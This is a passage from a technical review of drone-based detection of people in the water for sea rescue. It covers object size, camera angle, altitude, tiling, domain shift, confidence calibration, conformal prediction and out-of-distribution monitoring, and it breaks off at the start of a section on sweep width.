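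Most swimmers in drone images are very small. Ruan and colleagues found that 83% of the swimmers labelled in SeaDronesSee were smaller than 16 by 16 pixels, probably measured after the images were shrunk to the network's 640-pixel input. In Ning and Vandewalle's test, about half of the people had boxes smaller than 32 by 32 pixels in the original frames, or about 11 by 11 after shrinking. On sharp frames, the better of their two conventional detectors had a strict average precision (AP) of 15.6 for all people and 3.5 for these small ones. Some of that gap comes from the strict overlap rule, which lowers scores sharply for small boxes.

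### Viewing angle

Altitude determines the size of a person in the image only when the camera points straight down, because every part of the image then has the same scale. Tilting the camera towards the horizon brings in water that is much further away, where a person appears smaller.

With the same lens at 50 metres and a camera pitch of −30 degrees, a 25 cm head in a widescreen still 4,000 pixels across spans about 12 pixels at the bottom edge, 7 in the centre and 2 at the top. People in the centre appear the same size as in a vertical picture taken from 100 metres. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) lists this variation within one image among the main difficulties of finding people from the air.

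In one example from Li and colleagues, the detector missed two people in the distance even though the drone was only 12 metres up, with the camera at −25 degrees. *UAV-Based Person Detection with Frame and Event Sensors* (Palacios, Redondo Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a drone hovered about 20 metres up and 150 to 200 metres offshore from beaches in Tenerife. A nearby beachgoer filled roughly 10 by 30 pixels, and the best detector reached an AP50 of only 21%, averaged over beachgoers, bathers and surfers. An old network and greyscale images also lowered that score. Because the drone flew so low, a table of results by altitude would put these images in its lowest band, which is supposed to be the easiest.

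The angle also changes which parts of a person are visible. From overhead, water reflects only about 2% of the light, so a camera can often see the torso and limbs below the surface. Li and colleagues show a correct detection of a fully immersed person from 86 metres. At a pitch of −10 degrees, the water reflects about 35% of the light, and the reflected sky hides most of the body below the surface, so only the head is visible.

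Refraction, the bending of light as it leaves the water, has a smaller effect. From directly above, a body just under the surface looks about a quarter shallower than it is, which hardly changes its size in the image. At a pitch of −30 degrees, legs half a metre down appear displaced by about 40 cm, and passing waves keep changing this displacement, so the outline wobbles.

Partly submerged bodies also complicate the scoring. In one example from Ruan and colleagues, the label covers the whole swimmer, but the standard YOLOv11 boxed only the part above water. If the label is 1.6 by 0.5 metres and the detector boxes only the 25 cm head, the IoU is 0.08, far too low for the swimmer to count as found in a benchmark.

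The appearance of boats changes even more with viewing angle. From above, a boat is a long pointed shape with its deck in view, while from the side it is a low hull with a cabin or mast on top. Zhao and Song (2024), in *Enhancing two-stage object detection models via data-driven anchor box optimization*, found that boats in SeaDronesSee range from 165 pixels in area to several hundred thousand. Because the cameras mostly pointed straight down when the drones flew high, many of the small boats in the training images appear from above. Small boats near the horizon, seen from the side by a low-flying drone, are less common in those images.

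The evidence on how much a shallow viewing angle lowers detection accuracy is mixed. *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* splits its contest results into three equal ranges of camera pitch. The winner's strict mAP was 23% in the shallowest range, compared with 65% and 64% in the other two, and every other entry showed the same pattern. The organisers attribute this to tiny objects near the horizon and swimmers who barely show above the water, but they add that there were fewer images at shallow angles.

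Varga and colleagues found no such pattern on the first version of the same data set. In their shallowest band, 7 to 23 degrees below the horizon, the AP50 of six networks ranged from 7% to 68%, and the best network scored higher there than at any other angle. Such large differences between networks suggest that the band held too few images, or too few different scenes, to show whether the pattern exists.

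### How detection changes with altitude

Li and colleagues (the group that included Taipalmaa) described their 2020 paper as the first to measure how detection of people in the water changes with altitude. They took 458 photographs of people swimming and standing near the beach of Littoistenjärvi, a lake close to Turku, from heights of up to 143 metres. The camera had a 24 mm equivalent lens, took stills 4,000 pixels wide and mostly pointed straight down. The water was mostly still and the weather good. They retrained YOLOv3, a general-purpose detector from 2018, on three quarters of the photographs and tested it on the rest. They did this four times, so that each photograph was used for testing once.

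When the drone was below 60 metres, more than 98.8% of detections with a confidence score above 0.5 were correct. Above 90 metres, 83.3% were correct, apparently with the same score threshold. Li and colleagues counted a box as correct if its IoU with a person was at least 0.1. They don't report how many boxes were detected above 90 metres, and there may have been only a few. Five correct boxes out of six would give 83.3%.

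Both percentages are precision, so they do not measure how many people the detector missed. The miss rate depends heavily on the matching rule. It is under 10% with the 100-pixel rule and over half with an IoU of 0.5.

Neither rule gives a fair comparison between altitudes. A hundred pixels span six times the distance on the water from 120 metres as from 20, so the 100-pixel rule becomes more lenient as the drone climbs and can hide a rise in misses. The IoU rule becomes stricter, because an error of a few pixels reduces the overlap more for a smaller box. Counting any box within a fixed distance of the person on the water, say two metres, would apply the same standard at every altitude.

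Splitting the photographs at random into training and test sets is another weakness. Pictures taken moments apart over one beach show the same swimmers in the same light, so many test pictures probably had a near-copy in the training set. Taipalmaa and colleagues later kept footage of this lake out of training, and their detector did much worse there than on waters it had trained on. The 2020 percentages were therefore measured under nearly ideal conditions.

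The 90-metre limit can be converted for other cameras using the ground sampling distance, the length of ground each pixel covers. In Li and colleagues' stills, this was 3.4 cm at 90 metres. A full-HD video camera with the same lens covers 3.4 cm per pixel at 43 metres. The conversion is only approximate because the network shrinks the stills before processing them, by an amount not given in the paper.

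SeaDronesSee has far more images and covers a much wider range of heights, but scores on it do not fall steadily with altitude. The table gives the AP50 of the best network that Varga and colleagues tested.

| Altitude | AP50 |
|---|---|
| 5–56 m | 56.8 |
| 55–106 m | 54.6 |
| 106–157 m | 49.2 |
| 157–208 m | 65.0 |
| 208–259 m | 78.3 |

In the 2023 contest, accuracy again rose at the highest altitudes. The winner's strict mAP was 62% in the low third, 57% in the middle third and 68% in the high third. The organisers suggest that images taken from high up are easier because the camera nearly always points straight down.

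That may be part of the reason, but the images suggest others. Ahmed and Pizarro (2025), in *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning*, examined the training and validation images of the second version. The only ones with a recorded altitude above 140 metres came from a camera with a 50-degree field of view and were about 1,230 pixels wide. From 200 metres, each pixel covers 15 cm, and a head spans less than two pixels. A detector cannot find upright swimmers better in these images than in sharp ones taken from 50 metres.

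More probably, the scores in the high band reflect what is labelled there. Annotators mark only the people they can see, so failing to detect someone too small to see does not lower the score. The mix of boats and swimmers may also differ between bands, and a fixed-wing drone flying regular lines produces many similar pictures that end up in both the training and test sets. To avoid the labelling problem, researchers would need another source for the swimmers' positions, such as satellite-positioning trackers on their caps.

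Taipalmaa and colleagues grouped swimmers by the area of their bounding boxes, in four groups from under 25 pixels to over 100, and found that detection became harder as the boxes shrank. Grouping by box size avoids confusing altitude with distance, but it still leaves out people who were never labeled because nobody could see them.

*The Gap Is in the Geometry* (2026), a meta-analysis of research on aerial images and video, concludes that altitude, view and object size govern accuracy and that scaling up brings little improvement. But recent papers on finding people in the water seldom report results in a way that tests this. Ruan and colleagues give scores only by object class and size, although the dataset they used, SeaDronesSee, records altitude for most of its images. Ning and Vandewalle pooled footage from all heights, and Palacios and colleagues flew at a single height.

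### Finer grids and smaller tiles

One remedy is to add a detection layer that works on a finer grid. Ruan and colleagues compared the small version of YOLOv11 with a variant that also predicts boxes on a grid with a stride of 4, where a person of 8 by 9 pixels covers about four cells instead of one. Recall rose from 62.6% to 69.0% and precision from 75.6% to 78.7%, with about a third more computation. The strict mAP fell slightly, from 41.1% to 40.4%, because accuracy dropped for boats and jet skis while it rose a little for swimmers. For rescue, the gains outweigh the extra computation and the slightly lower mAP.

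Their own network, SeaLSOD-YOLO, goes further and feeds the grid with a stride of 2 into all the later stages. It reached a recall of 73.5% and raised the AP50 for swimmers from 70% to 78%, but needed 59% more computation than the original. Ruan and colleagues report smaller gains in their introduction than in their tables, 4.2 points of recall instead of 10.9, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The network processed 256 images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, but they did not time it on a computer that a drone could carry.

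Some detectors have a related weakness that is easy to correct. They start from template boxes of fixed sizes, called anchors, and learn to adjust the ones that overlap an object well. The smallest default template in a popular software library is 32 pixels wide. When Zhao and Song grouped the labelled boxes in SeaDronesSee by size, the smallest group averaged about 11 by 12 pixels. A box of that size can have an IoU of at most 0.12 with a 32-pixel template, so the network gets few good examples of small objects to learn from. Templates fitted to the data raised AP by 45.8% relative to the defaults, but by only 10% relative to the smaller templates that the data set's makers recommend. The gains were largest for people and life jackets on boats, so they may be smaller for people in the water. Many newer detectors do not use templates.

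Tiling avoids shrinking the picture, which removes detail that a finer grid cannot restore. Taipalmaa and colleagues cut each full-HD frame into a 4-by-4 grid of tiles, each 480 by 256 pixels, and ran the detector on every tile. This keeps the original ground sampling distance, so a head seen from 100 metres spans about 3 pixels instead of 0.8, but it takes 16 times the computation.

Tiling helped only after Taipalmaa and colleagues added enlarged tiles to the training images. A network trained only on shrunken frames did badly on tiles, because the swimmers in them were four times as wide as any it had learned from. Adding tiles to the training set improved the results even when the test images were not tiled, and it adds no computation during a search. Using tiles in both training and testing produced the fewest misses. This combination found more of the small swimmers than the plain detector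 and made far fewer false detections, but the plain detector did better on the largest boxes.

Tiling can also split a swimmer between two tiles. Taipalmaa and colleagues merged any boxes within 10 pixels of each other into one. From 100 metres, 10 pixels are about 80 cm of water, so two people holding on to each other would become one detection. Overlapping tiles make such splits less likely but add computation. With 640-pixel tiles that overlap by 20%, a 4K frame requires 32 tiles and a 20-megapixel photo requires 77. Palacios and colleagues used 56 small overlapping tiles and processed about two images a second on a Jetson Orin Nano, the same type of compact board that Ning and Vandewalle used.

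Taipalmaa and colleagues hoped to avoid this by running the detector on the shrunken frame with a low threshold and then zooming in on anything it reported, but it reported nothing in shrunken frames from greater heights. The same problem limits the plan Li and colleagues proposed in 2020, in which the drone searches from high up and descends to check each detection, because the drone would not descend to check a person the detector had missed. The method of Xu and colleagues partly avoids the problem by looking for small moving spots in the reduced image, since a person too small to recognise can still be visible as a spot.

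### Adjusting the image to the altitude

Cutting every picture into the same tiles wastes computation at low altitude, where people are already large. Ahmed and Pizarro therefore use the drone's altitude to decide how many pixels each picture needs:

1. They calculate the smallest picture width, in pixels, that still shows a person clearly enough.
2. They shrink the picture to the next larger of several preset widths, which are 640, 1,152, 1,664 pixels and so on in steps of 512.
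3. They cut the result into tiles of 640 by 640 pixels that overlap by 20%.
4. They run a small YOLO network on each tile and merge the duplicate boxes.

The first step uses this formula, in which h is the altitude, φ the camera's field of view, *obj* the area of a person in square metres and *rec* the number of pixels that a person must cover:

required width = 2h × tan(φ/2) × √(*rec*/*obj*)

The term before the square root is the width of the strip of sea, and the root is the number of pixels needed per metre. Ahmed and Pizarro set *obj* to 0.48 square metres, a body 1.6 by 0.3 metres, and *rec* to 80 pixels, which gives 12.9 pixels per metre. For a drone at 60 metres with a field of view of 65 degrees, the strip is 76 metres wide and the required image width is 986 pixels. The software shrinks the 3,840-pixel-wide frame to 1,152 pixels, which takes two tiles across instead of eight.

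Two versions were tested on SeaDronesSee. The version with more pixels uses the next larger preset width at lower altitudes. The scores are percentages averaged over all object classes.

| Method | Strict mAP | AP50 | AP50, small objects | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture shrunk to 640 pixels | 16 | 35 | 34 | 7.0 |
| Fixed tiles at full resolution | 34 | 62 | 42 | 0.6 |
| Altitude-based, fewer pixels | 25 | 48 | 45 | 2.6 |
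| Altitude-based, more pixels | 27 | 52 | 47 | 1.9 |

Ahmed and Pizarro emphasise the results on small objects, where the altitude-based method scored 38% higher than the shrunken picture and also beat fixed tiling while running at least three times as fast. Fixed tiling was clearly the best on overall accuracy, however, with an AP50 of 62% against 52%.

The results for small objects are probably not directly comparable. In the benchmark, an object is small if it covers fewer than 32 by 32 pixels. About 40% of the objects in the original pictures were larger than that and counted as medium-sized, but most of these became small after the altitude-based shrinking. The 47% for altitude-based shrinking therefore seems to include many objects that were easy to see in the original pictures, while the 42% for fixed tiles covers only the hardest ones. One could check this by scoring both methods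 on the same swimmers.

The version with fewer pixels also falls below the formula's requirement at some altitudes. It shrinks 4K frames to 640 pixels at altitudes up to 50 metres, where the formula requires 822, and to 1,152 pixels at 90 metres, where it requires 1,480. The other version meets the requirement for 4K frames at every altitude, which may help explain its higher score, but pictures from the greatest heights can fall below the requirement in both versions.

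The requirement is too low for many people in the water because it assumes a body lying flat in full view. At 12.9 pixels per metre, a head alone covers about 8 pixels, a tenth of the 80 that Ahmed and Pizarro consider necessary. Reaching 80 would take about ten times as many pixels in the image, which a 4K camera with a 65-degree field of view could provide only up to about 75 metres. Below that height, the altitude-based method discards detail that the camera recorded. From 50 metres, a head is about 15 pixels wide in the camera's original image and 2.5 pixels wide in the reduced version.

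The formula also applies only to a camera that points straight down. If the drone flies at 50 metres with the camera at −30 degrees, the sea at the centre of the picture is 100 metres away. A body there would cover at most 39 pixels, even in the higher-resolution version. A better method would calculate the distance separately for each part of the picture and use more tiles near the top.

The test images limit what can be concluded from the scores. Ahmed and Pizarro mixed the public training and validation images and split them again at random, so similar frames probably appear on both sides of the new split. About 3,200 of the roughly 10,500 images had no recorded altitude. They estimated from the apparent size of boats that most of these came from above 200 metres, and shrank them all to one fixed size. They have not yet run the method on a drone's own computer.

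The detector's processing speed matters less at height than it appears from the table, because a person stays in view for longer. When the drone flies at 120 metres and 10 metres a second, a person is in view for about ten seconds, so a detector processing 1.9 images a second has about 19 chances to find them. The true number would be lower, since images taken from high up need more tiles than the average image.

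Another approach gives the network the altitude instead of changing the picture. Varga and colleagues tested a network in which some layers exist in five versions, each trained on one band of altitude, and the drone's log determines which version processes a picture. Its AP50, averaged over the five bands, rose only from 35.1 to 35.9. About 70% of the gain came from the middle band and most of the rest from the one above it. The same method with five bands of camera angle raised the average by 3.1 points and the score for the shallowest band by 9.2, without slowing the network. This is consistent with the other evidence that altitude alone is a poor guide to how a person looks. Neither version adds pixels, so neither can detect a swimmer who is no longer visible in the picture.

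### When the altitude reading is wrong

These methods all rely on the drone's altitude reading, which often has errors. Many drones report their height above the take-off point. The drone used by Li and colleagues did this, but it took off from just above the water, so the error was small. A drone that takes off from a ship's deck 20 metres above the sea reports 30 metres when it is 50 metres above the water.

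In Ahmed and Pizarro's formula the required width is proportional to altitude, so an error in the altitude reading causes a proportional error in the width. At a reading of 30 metres, the version with more pixels shrinks a 4K frame to a width of 640 pixels. A body would then cover about 135 pixels if the true height were 30 metres, but only 48 if it were 50 metres, well below the minimum of 80. The same 20-metre error has less effect higher up. At a reading of 100 metres, a body loses about a third of its pixels.

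Many drones also measure height by air pressure, and a pressure change of one hectopascal due to weather shifts the reading by about 8 metres. Changing weather during a long flight could therefore add to the error from the take-off point.

An altitude reading that is too low can cause the software to miss people, while one that is too high only adds computing time because the software uses more tiles than it needs. A rescue service should therefore add the height of the deck or cliff, plus a margin, to the reading before the software chooses a picture size. The software should also recognize missing readings. In SeaDronesSee, an altitude of 0 means that no value exists, and many of those pictures come from the greatest heights. Software that treated 0 as a real altitude would choose the coarsest setting for many of the pictures that need the finest.

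Varga and colleagues mention sensor errors but do not analyse them, and Ahmed and Pizarro do not test their method with wrong readings. Researchers could easily run such a test on existing images by adding errors of 10, 20 and 30 metres to the logged altitudes and counting how many more swimmers the detector misses.

The image itself can be used to check the altitude. Ahmed and Pizarro estimate it from the size of boats, but their method needs an object of known size in view, which empty sea does not offer. Networks that estimate distance from a single image are another possibility. *AerialMetric* (2026) tested several on drone images. Without extra training, their accuracy dropped steeply between 80 and 120 metres, and they did very badly when the camera pointed straight down, as it does on many search drones. One network retrained on aerial images stayed above 80% accuracy at every altitude.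 Open water would be a harder test, since small waves seen from nearby can look like large waves seen from far away. A laser or radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the surface directly, would be more dependable.

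## Waters the detector was not trained on, and whether its confidence can be trusted

A detector can fail even when the picture is sharp, the sun is behind the camera and the swimmer is twenty pixels wide. Its training images come from certain waters, months and cameras, and the search area may look quite different. This difference, called domain shift, can increase misses and false detections. It can also make the confidence scores misleading, so the operator gets no warning of these errors.

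### What changes between training and use

Domain shift overlaps with the effects of glare and altitude, but it may be remedied by training on images of the new conditions. For example, a swimmer who fills twenty pixels in brown river water may be easy to find once the detector has trained on such water. More training does not restore the detail missing from a swimmer who fills only two pixels and is hard to find in any water. Glare counts as domain shift only for a detector whose training images contained little of it.

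*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) lists several causes. Light, weather and the camera change how everything looks. Objects may be more or less common than in training, or appear at other sizes and against other backgrounds. The labellers of two data sets may also have followed different rules. Several of these usually change at once. For instance, the Finnish person-in-water footage dates from June to mid-September and shows people in swimwear. In a November search of the same bay, the sun would be lower, the surface perhaps rougher, and the casualty in a winter coat.

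Changing the camera can affect a detector as much as changing the waters. *Applying deep learning to enhance person detection* reports that models trained on visible-light images transferred poorly to infrared, whereas features learned from infrared images improved detection in visible light. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), which studies the detection of drones in thermal images, also reports that transfer depends strongly on which data set is used for training and which for testing. On one data set, 3% of reported boxes were false when the detector had trained on the same set, and 76% when it had trained on another.

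### The test on an unfamiliar lake

Taipalmaa and colleagues ran the most relevant test for people in the water. They trained on three sites around Turku and tested on a fourth, the lake at Littoinen, filmed on a different day. They again applied their half-the-frames window rule.

Performance fell sharply for both versions of the detector. The version that processes the whole shrunken image kept fairly high precision but missed more swimmers, while the tiled version kept fairly high recall but produced many false detections. A likely reason is that tiling preserves detail in everything, including rocks, plants and birds that the detector has not learned to ignore, whereas shrinking the image blurs these objects and the swimmers alike.

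The window rule did not prevent this drop, because an unfamiliar rock looks much the same in every frame.

A crew would notice the tiled detector's failure more easily than the whole-image detector's. The tiled detector's false boxes would fill the operator's screen within minutes, while the whole-image detector would show a few mostly correct boxes, just as it does when it works well.

The test used only one lake, so it cannot separate the effect of the water from that of the day or the light. The lake was also in the same region as the training sites and filmed with the same drone. Taipalmaa and colleagues expect much worse results in another climate. When Li and colleagues trained and tested on photographs of the lake, nearly all confident detections from below 60 metres were correct, so the lake itself is not especially difficult.

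### How the division of the data flatters a detector

Most published scores come from test images that resemble the training images far more than images from a real search would. The degree of resemblance depends on how researchers split the data into training and test sets.

Splitting images at random is the most lenient method, because video frames taken a moment apart are almost identical. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports such overlaps in most of the image collections it examined, and finds that networks memorise near-identical images as well as exact copies. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) measured the problem in VisDrone, a collection of drone images of cities. It used a separate network to compare each validation image with the training images, and counted pairs with a similarity above 0.95 as near-duplicates. Grouping similar images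 and keeping each group on one side of the split removed 98.5% of this overlap. The method does not need flight logs, so researchers could apply it to older maritime data.

Venkat and Anjali examined a repackaged version of HERIDAL, a set of aerial images from mountain search exercises, and found that 66 of its 103 test images were exact copies of training images. In a thermal data set, they inferred 39 recording blocks from the file numbers, and every block had frames on both sides of the published split. Their small detector found 32.7% of people with that split but only 12.3% when they held out whole blocks, and its false alarms rose from 0.11 to 0.18 per frame. The comparison is rough because they had chosen some settings using frames from the held-out blocks.

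Keeping short clips together when splitting the data helps less than one might expect. In *Zero-shot Shark Tracking and Biometrics from Aerial Imagery*, Lalgudi, Leone and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find nurse sharks in drone video from Costa Rica. They cut five videos into 1.5-second blocks of 45 frames and put each block wholly into training, validation or testing. On the test blocks, a detector called DETR found 99% of the sharks at an IoU of 0.35.

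They also kept two whole videos out of training. DETR and a YOLO network still worked well at lenient IoU thresholds on the video filmed on the same day and at the same place as two training videos. On the other, filmed on a different day in different weather, the YOLO network found about 3% of the sharks and DETR found none, even at an IoU of 0.1. The sharks were visible in this video, since software that traces outlines from boxes did as well on it as on the first when people drew the boxes by hand.

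Recordings from the same place can differ enough to cause a similar failure. For example, all three of Ning and Vandewalle's systems scored close to zero on the MOBDrone test recording. Blur cannot fully explain this, because the event-based system used the original sharp video. Splitting the frames randomly would have put some from that recording into the training set and probably hidden the failure.

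| What is kept apart | What test and training images can still share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual images | The same swimmer a moment earlier | Li and colleagues |
| Short clips | Place, day, light and often the same swimmer | The main shark test by Lalgudi and colleagues |
| Whole recordings | Place, camera and perhaps the day | Ning and Vandewalle; Palacios and colleagues |
| Whole sites | Region, season and camera | The Littoinen test by Taipalmaa and colleagues |

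Palacios and colleagues put each video from Tenerife into a single set but deliberately included all four beaches in every set. Their best F1 score was only 0.215 out of 1, even though the detector had trained on videos from the same beaches.

Average scores can hide failures even with a strict train-test split. In *Why Domain Matters*, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) sorted underwater images by measurable properties such as visibility and illumination, and found failures that the overall scores had hidden. For images of the sea surface, natural categories would be water colour, wave height and people's clothing.

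### What a confidence score means

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of the boxes scoring about 0.6, roughly 60% should hold a person. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the boxes into bands by score, take the difference between the mean score and the precision in each band, and average these differences, weighting each band by its share of the boxes:

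ECE = sum over bands of (share of boxes in the band) × |mean score − precision|

In an invented example, a detector reports 100 boxes at a familiar site and 100 with the same scores at a new one.

| Mean score in band | Boxes | Correct at familiar site | Correct at new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 8 (0.20) | 4 (0.10) |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 (0.60) | 6 (0.20) |
| 0.9 | 30 | 27 (0.90) | 15 (0.50) |

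At the familiar site, only the lowest confidence band is miscalibrated, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. At the new site, it is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.32. The operator sees the same scores at both sites, but half of the most confident boxes at the new site are wrong.

A poor detector can still have a low ECE. If a detector gave every box a score of 0.5 and half of the boxes were correct, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help anyone choose which box to check first. ECE also covers only reported boxes, so it gives no information about people the detector missed.

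For small targets, the result also depends on the rule for counting a box as correct. Under the usual IoU rule, a detector can seem overconfident about swimmers even when its boxes are accurate enough to guide a boat. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of road scenes, reports two versions of the measure adapted to detectors. D-ECE compares scores with precision as above, and LaECE also takes into account how closely the boxes fit.

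Calibration can fail at sea even if the water looks like the training images, because people are much rarer in a real search than in those images. This makes a box with a given score less likely to be correct, just as it lowers precision. Suppose boxes scored 0.6 are correct 60% of the time on footage with one swimmer in every frame. In a search where only one frame in 360 contains a person and false boxes are as frequent as before, a box with the same score has about a 0.4% chance of containing a person.

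Much of the evidence on calibration under changed conditions comes from networks that classify whole images. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network that recognises handwritten and printed digits had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.5% on the kind of images used to calibrate it and 16.2% on a different collection. Marnet, in a thesis on underwater images, calls neural networks' overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs a well-known problem.

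Venkat and Anjali provide indirect evidence for small people seen from the air. They measured how false alarms drifted at new locations. False alarms from their own miniature network drifted further than those from the standard YOLO network, to between 3.6 and 4.5 times the target. A score therefore did not mean the same thing on different mountainsides, and there is little reason to expect bays and lakes to be different.

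### Correcting the scores

Recalibration adjusts a trained detector's scores to match how often its detections are correct on a set of labelled images. The simplest method, temperature scaling, converts each score to log-odds, divides by a fixed number T and converts the result back to a score. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.3 becomes 0.40.

This corrects scores that are too extreme, but it would hardly help at the new site in the example, where the scores are too high in every band. Applying T = 2 there reduces the ECE only from 0.32 to 0.30, because it raises the low scores, which were already too high. Correcting the scores also requires subtracting a constant from all the log-odds, and estimating that constant requires labelled images from the new site.

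*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes methods that try to avoid that requirement. One fits the correction on artificially altered images, so it works only as far as the alterations resemble the real change. Another learns a separate correction for each of several sets of conditions and needs examples of all of them beforehand. A third adjusts the confidence score according to how far a new image lies from the training images.

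Neither temperature scaling nor the two-number version changes the order in which confidence ranks the boxes, so an operator must check as many false boxes as before to find a given share of the swimmers. Recalibration only gives a better estimate of that workload and of the odds that a box is correct.

A second network can re-rank the detections. In a test on mountain images, Venkat and Anjali sent the 16 highest-scoring crops from each frame, about 154 kilobytes in all, to a larger network on the ground, which rescored them. Recall rose from 44.9% to 53.7%. False detections fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per frame overall, but they fell at only 6 of the 15 locations, so the reduction may be chance. The larger network also cannot recover a person who is not among the 16 crops. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that, for detectors in general, improving a later stage does not help if an earlier one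 has already discarded the object.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), it needs a trained model and a separate set of labelled calibration examples. It makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

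The idea can be used to set a threshold for finding swimmers:

1. A team films 99 swimmers who were not in the training data.
2. For each swimmer, it records the highest score of any box on them, or 0 if there is none.
3. It ranks the 99 scores and takes the 90th highest as the threshold.

If the next swimmer is drawn in the same way as these 99, that swimmer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the detector has at least a 90% chance of reporting the swimmer. The procedure does not limit false boxes, so the threshold may let through a huge number of them. If ten or more of the 99 swimmers had no box at all, the threshold drops to 0 and the detector cannot provide a meaningful 90% guarantee.

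More commonly, researchers apply the method to box edges. *TriCCOT* (2026), a system for recognising objects in space, adjusts each edge of a box separately so that a chosen fraction of the true objects lies entirely inside their boxes. In a rescue, these margins could indicate how much water to show the operator around a detection. The guarantee does not cover missed people if the team calculates the margins only from objects the detector found.

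Both guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. A search at sea breaks this assumption because a new coast or season brings swimmers unlike the 99 calibration examples, and because many frames show the same swimmer. Three hundred frames of one swimmer are much closer to one example than to 300, so a calibration set with thousands of frames may contain only a few dozen independent cases.

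The guarantee also holds only on average across all the calibration conditions. Suppose four-fifths of the 99 swimmers were in calm water, where the detector finds 99% of people, and one-fifth were in waves, where it finds 54%. Overall it finds 90%, which meets the guarantee, but for a crew searching in waves it would miss nearly half the swimmers.

Some variants still work when the images change slightly. The runway paper mentions networks built so that a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output, which keeps the guarantee valid when someone deliberately tampers with the image. A different sea changes nearly every pixel, so a method designed for small changes offers little protection.

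### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

If the scores can't be trusted everywhere, software could at least warn the crew when conditions differ from those in the detector's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends that such software monitor the sensor data, the surrounding context, the flow of data, the model and its outputs.

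Context is the easiest to check because the drone already records its altitude and camera pitch, which software can compare with the ranges in the training data. The software should also check combinations, because the training images may include high flights and shallow camera angles but never both together. It can also predict where glint will fall and mark that part of the image as unreliable while the detector keeps working on the rest. Counting overexposed pixels would add a check on the image itself.

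Unfamiliar water is harder to recognise because no single measurement defines it. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested ready-made monitors, using search-and-rescue drones as their example. They trained networks to classify aerial scenes from one collection, then ran them on scenes from another, and one network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%.

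Monitors that judged one image at a time performed poorly. When set to flag 95% of the unfamiliar images, they also flagged 83 to 88% of the familiar ones. At two images a second, that would mean about 6,000 false warnings an hour.

Monitors that compared a whole batch of images with the training data did better, and some were reliable with only 16 images. Most improved with batches of 32 or 64. At two images a second, 64 images take 32 seconds to collect, and a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 320 metres in that time. That delay is acceptable for a warning about the whole search area but too long for a patch of glare. Successive drone frames are also much more alike than separate photographs, so a statistical test that treats them as independent may raise false warnings over ordinary water.

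These monitors detect that the images have changed, which does not always mean the detector is failing. In the same test, the best network still classified 91% of the unfamiliar scenes correctly. A crew that stopped using the detector at every warning would lose a useful tool on many flights.

Counting alerts per minute is another easy check, since a sudden rise suggests that the detector is reacting to something it was not trained on. This check would probably have revealed the tiled detector's false alerts at Littoinen, but not the whole-image detector's missed swimmers, because misses produce no extra alerts. To measure misses during a flight, the crew needs a target whose position it knows, such as a dummy or a volunteer.

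### Training on synthetic images

Collecting footage of people in cold, rough water is expensive and dangerous, so researchers also train detectors on artificial images. Martinez-Esteso and colleagues list ten such projects for sea rescue between 2019 and 2024. Several use game engines or 3D modelling software, while others start from real photographs. SafeSea, for example, changes the sea around real objects to imitate other sea states.

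A simulator can show a person in a dark coat in a winter storm and label their position exactly. But synthetic images introduce a domain shift of their own. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on them often do much worse on real images, because the objects, backgrounds, weather and camera characteristics differ. For detecting people from drones, *Coarse-to-Fine Hierarchical Alignment for UAV-based Human Detection using Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that badly handled synthetic data can make a detector perform worse than it would without the synthetic data.

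The common remedies, according to *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025), are to mix synthetic and real images or to finish training on real ones. Synthetic images are therefore best used to supplement real ones. They could plausibly narrow the gap for conditions that developers anticipate and simulate, but the sparkle and foam on water that confuse detectors are difficult to reproduce.

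Four of the ten projects in the survey tested their detectors on SeaDronesSee, and five used private data. Because of how SeaDronesSee is split, higher scores on it do not show whether the gap has narrowed. A better experiment would train one detector with the synthetic images and one without, then count each detector's misses and false detections at a real site that neither was trained on.

Testing detectors on synthetic images is also risky. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compared four systems for finding debris on roads. All four scored lower on synthetic images than on real ones, but their ranking stayed the same, so the synthetic test would have led to the right choice. An audit of five other drone tasks found that the synthetic images contained too few small targets. A synthetic test with too few small swimmers would make a detector look better than it is.

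Another approach is to use general-purpose models already trained on very large image collections. Lalgudi and colleagues combined two of them, without training on their own footage, and found 95% of the sharks in the video on which their trained detectors had failed. The average precision was only 0.49, which suggests many false detections. The system also ran on a data-centre processor and used later frames to interpret earlier ones, which is not possible in a live search. A nurse shark about 1.5 metres long is a much larger target than a swimmer's head, so the result may not carry over to people in the water.

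## From detector scores to the chance of finding the person

Even a perfectly calibrated detector gives only the chance that a particular box holds a person. Search planners need the chance that the whole flight finds the person, so that they can decide where to send the drone and when to move it elsewhere. Rescue services have long had a theory for this, which applies to any sensor, whether a lookout's eyes or a neural network.

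B. O. Koopman developed search theory to help the US Navy hunt submarines during the Second World War, and the US Coast Guard adapted it to rescue in the 1950s. *A Method for Determining Effective Sweep Widths for Land Searches* (Robe and Frost, 2002) explains it for rescue teams without much mathematics.

### Sweep width

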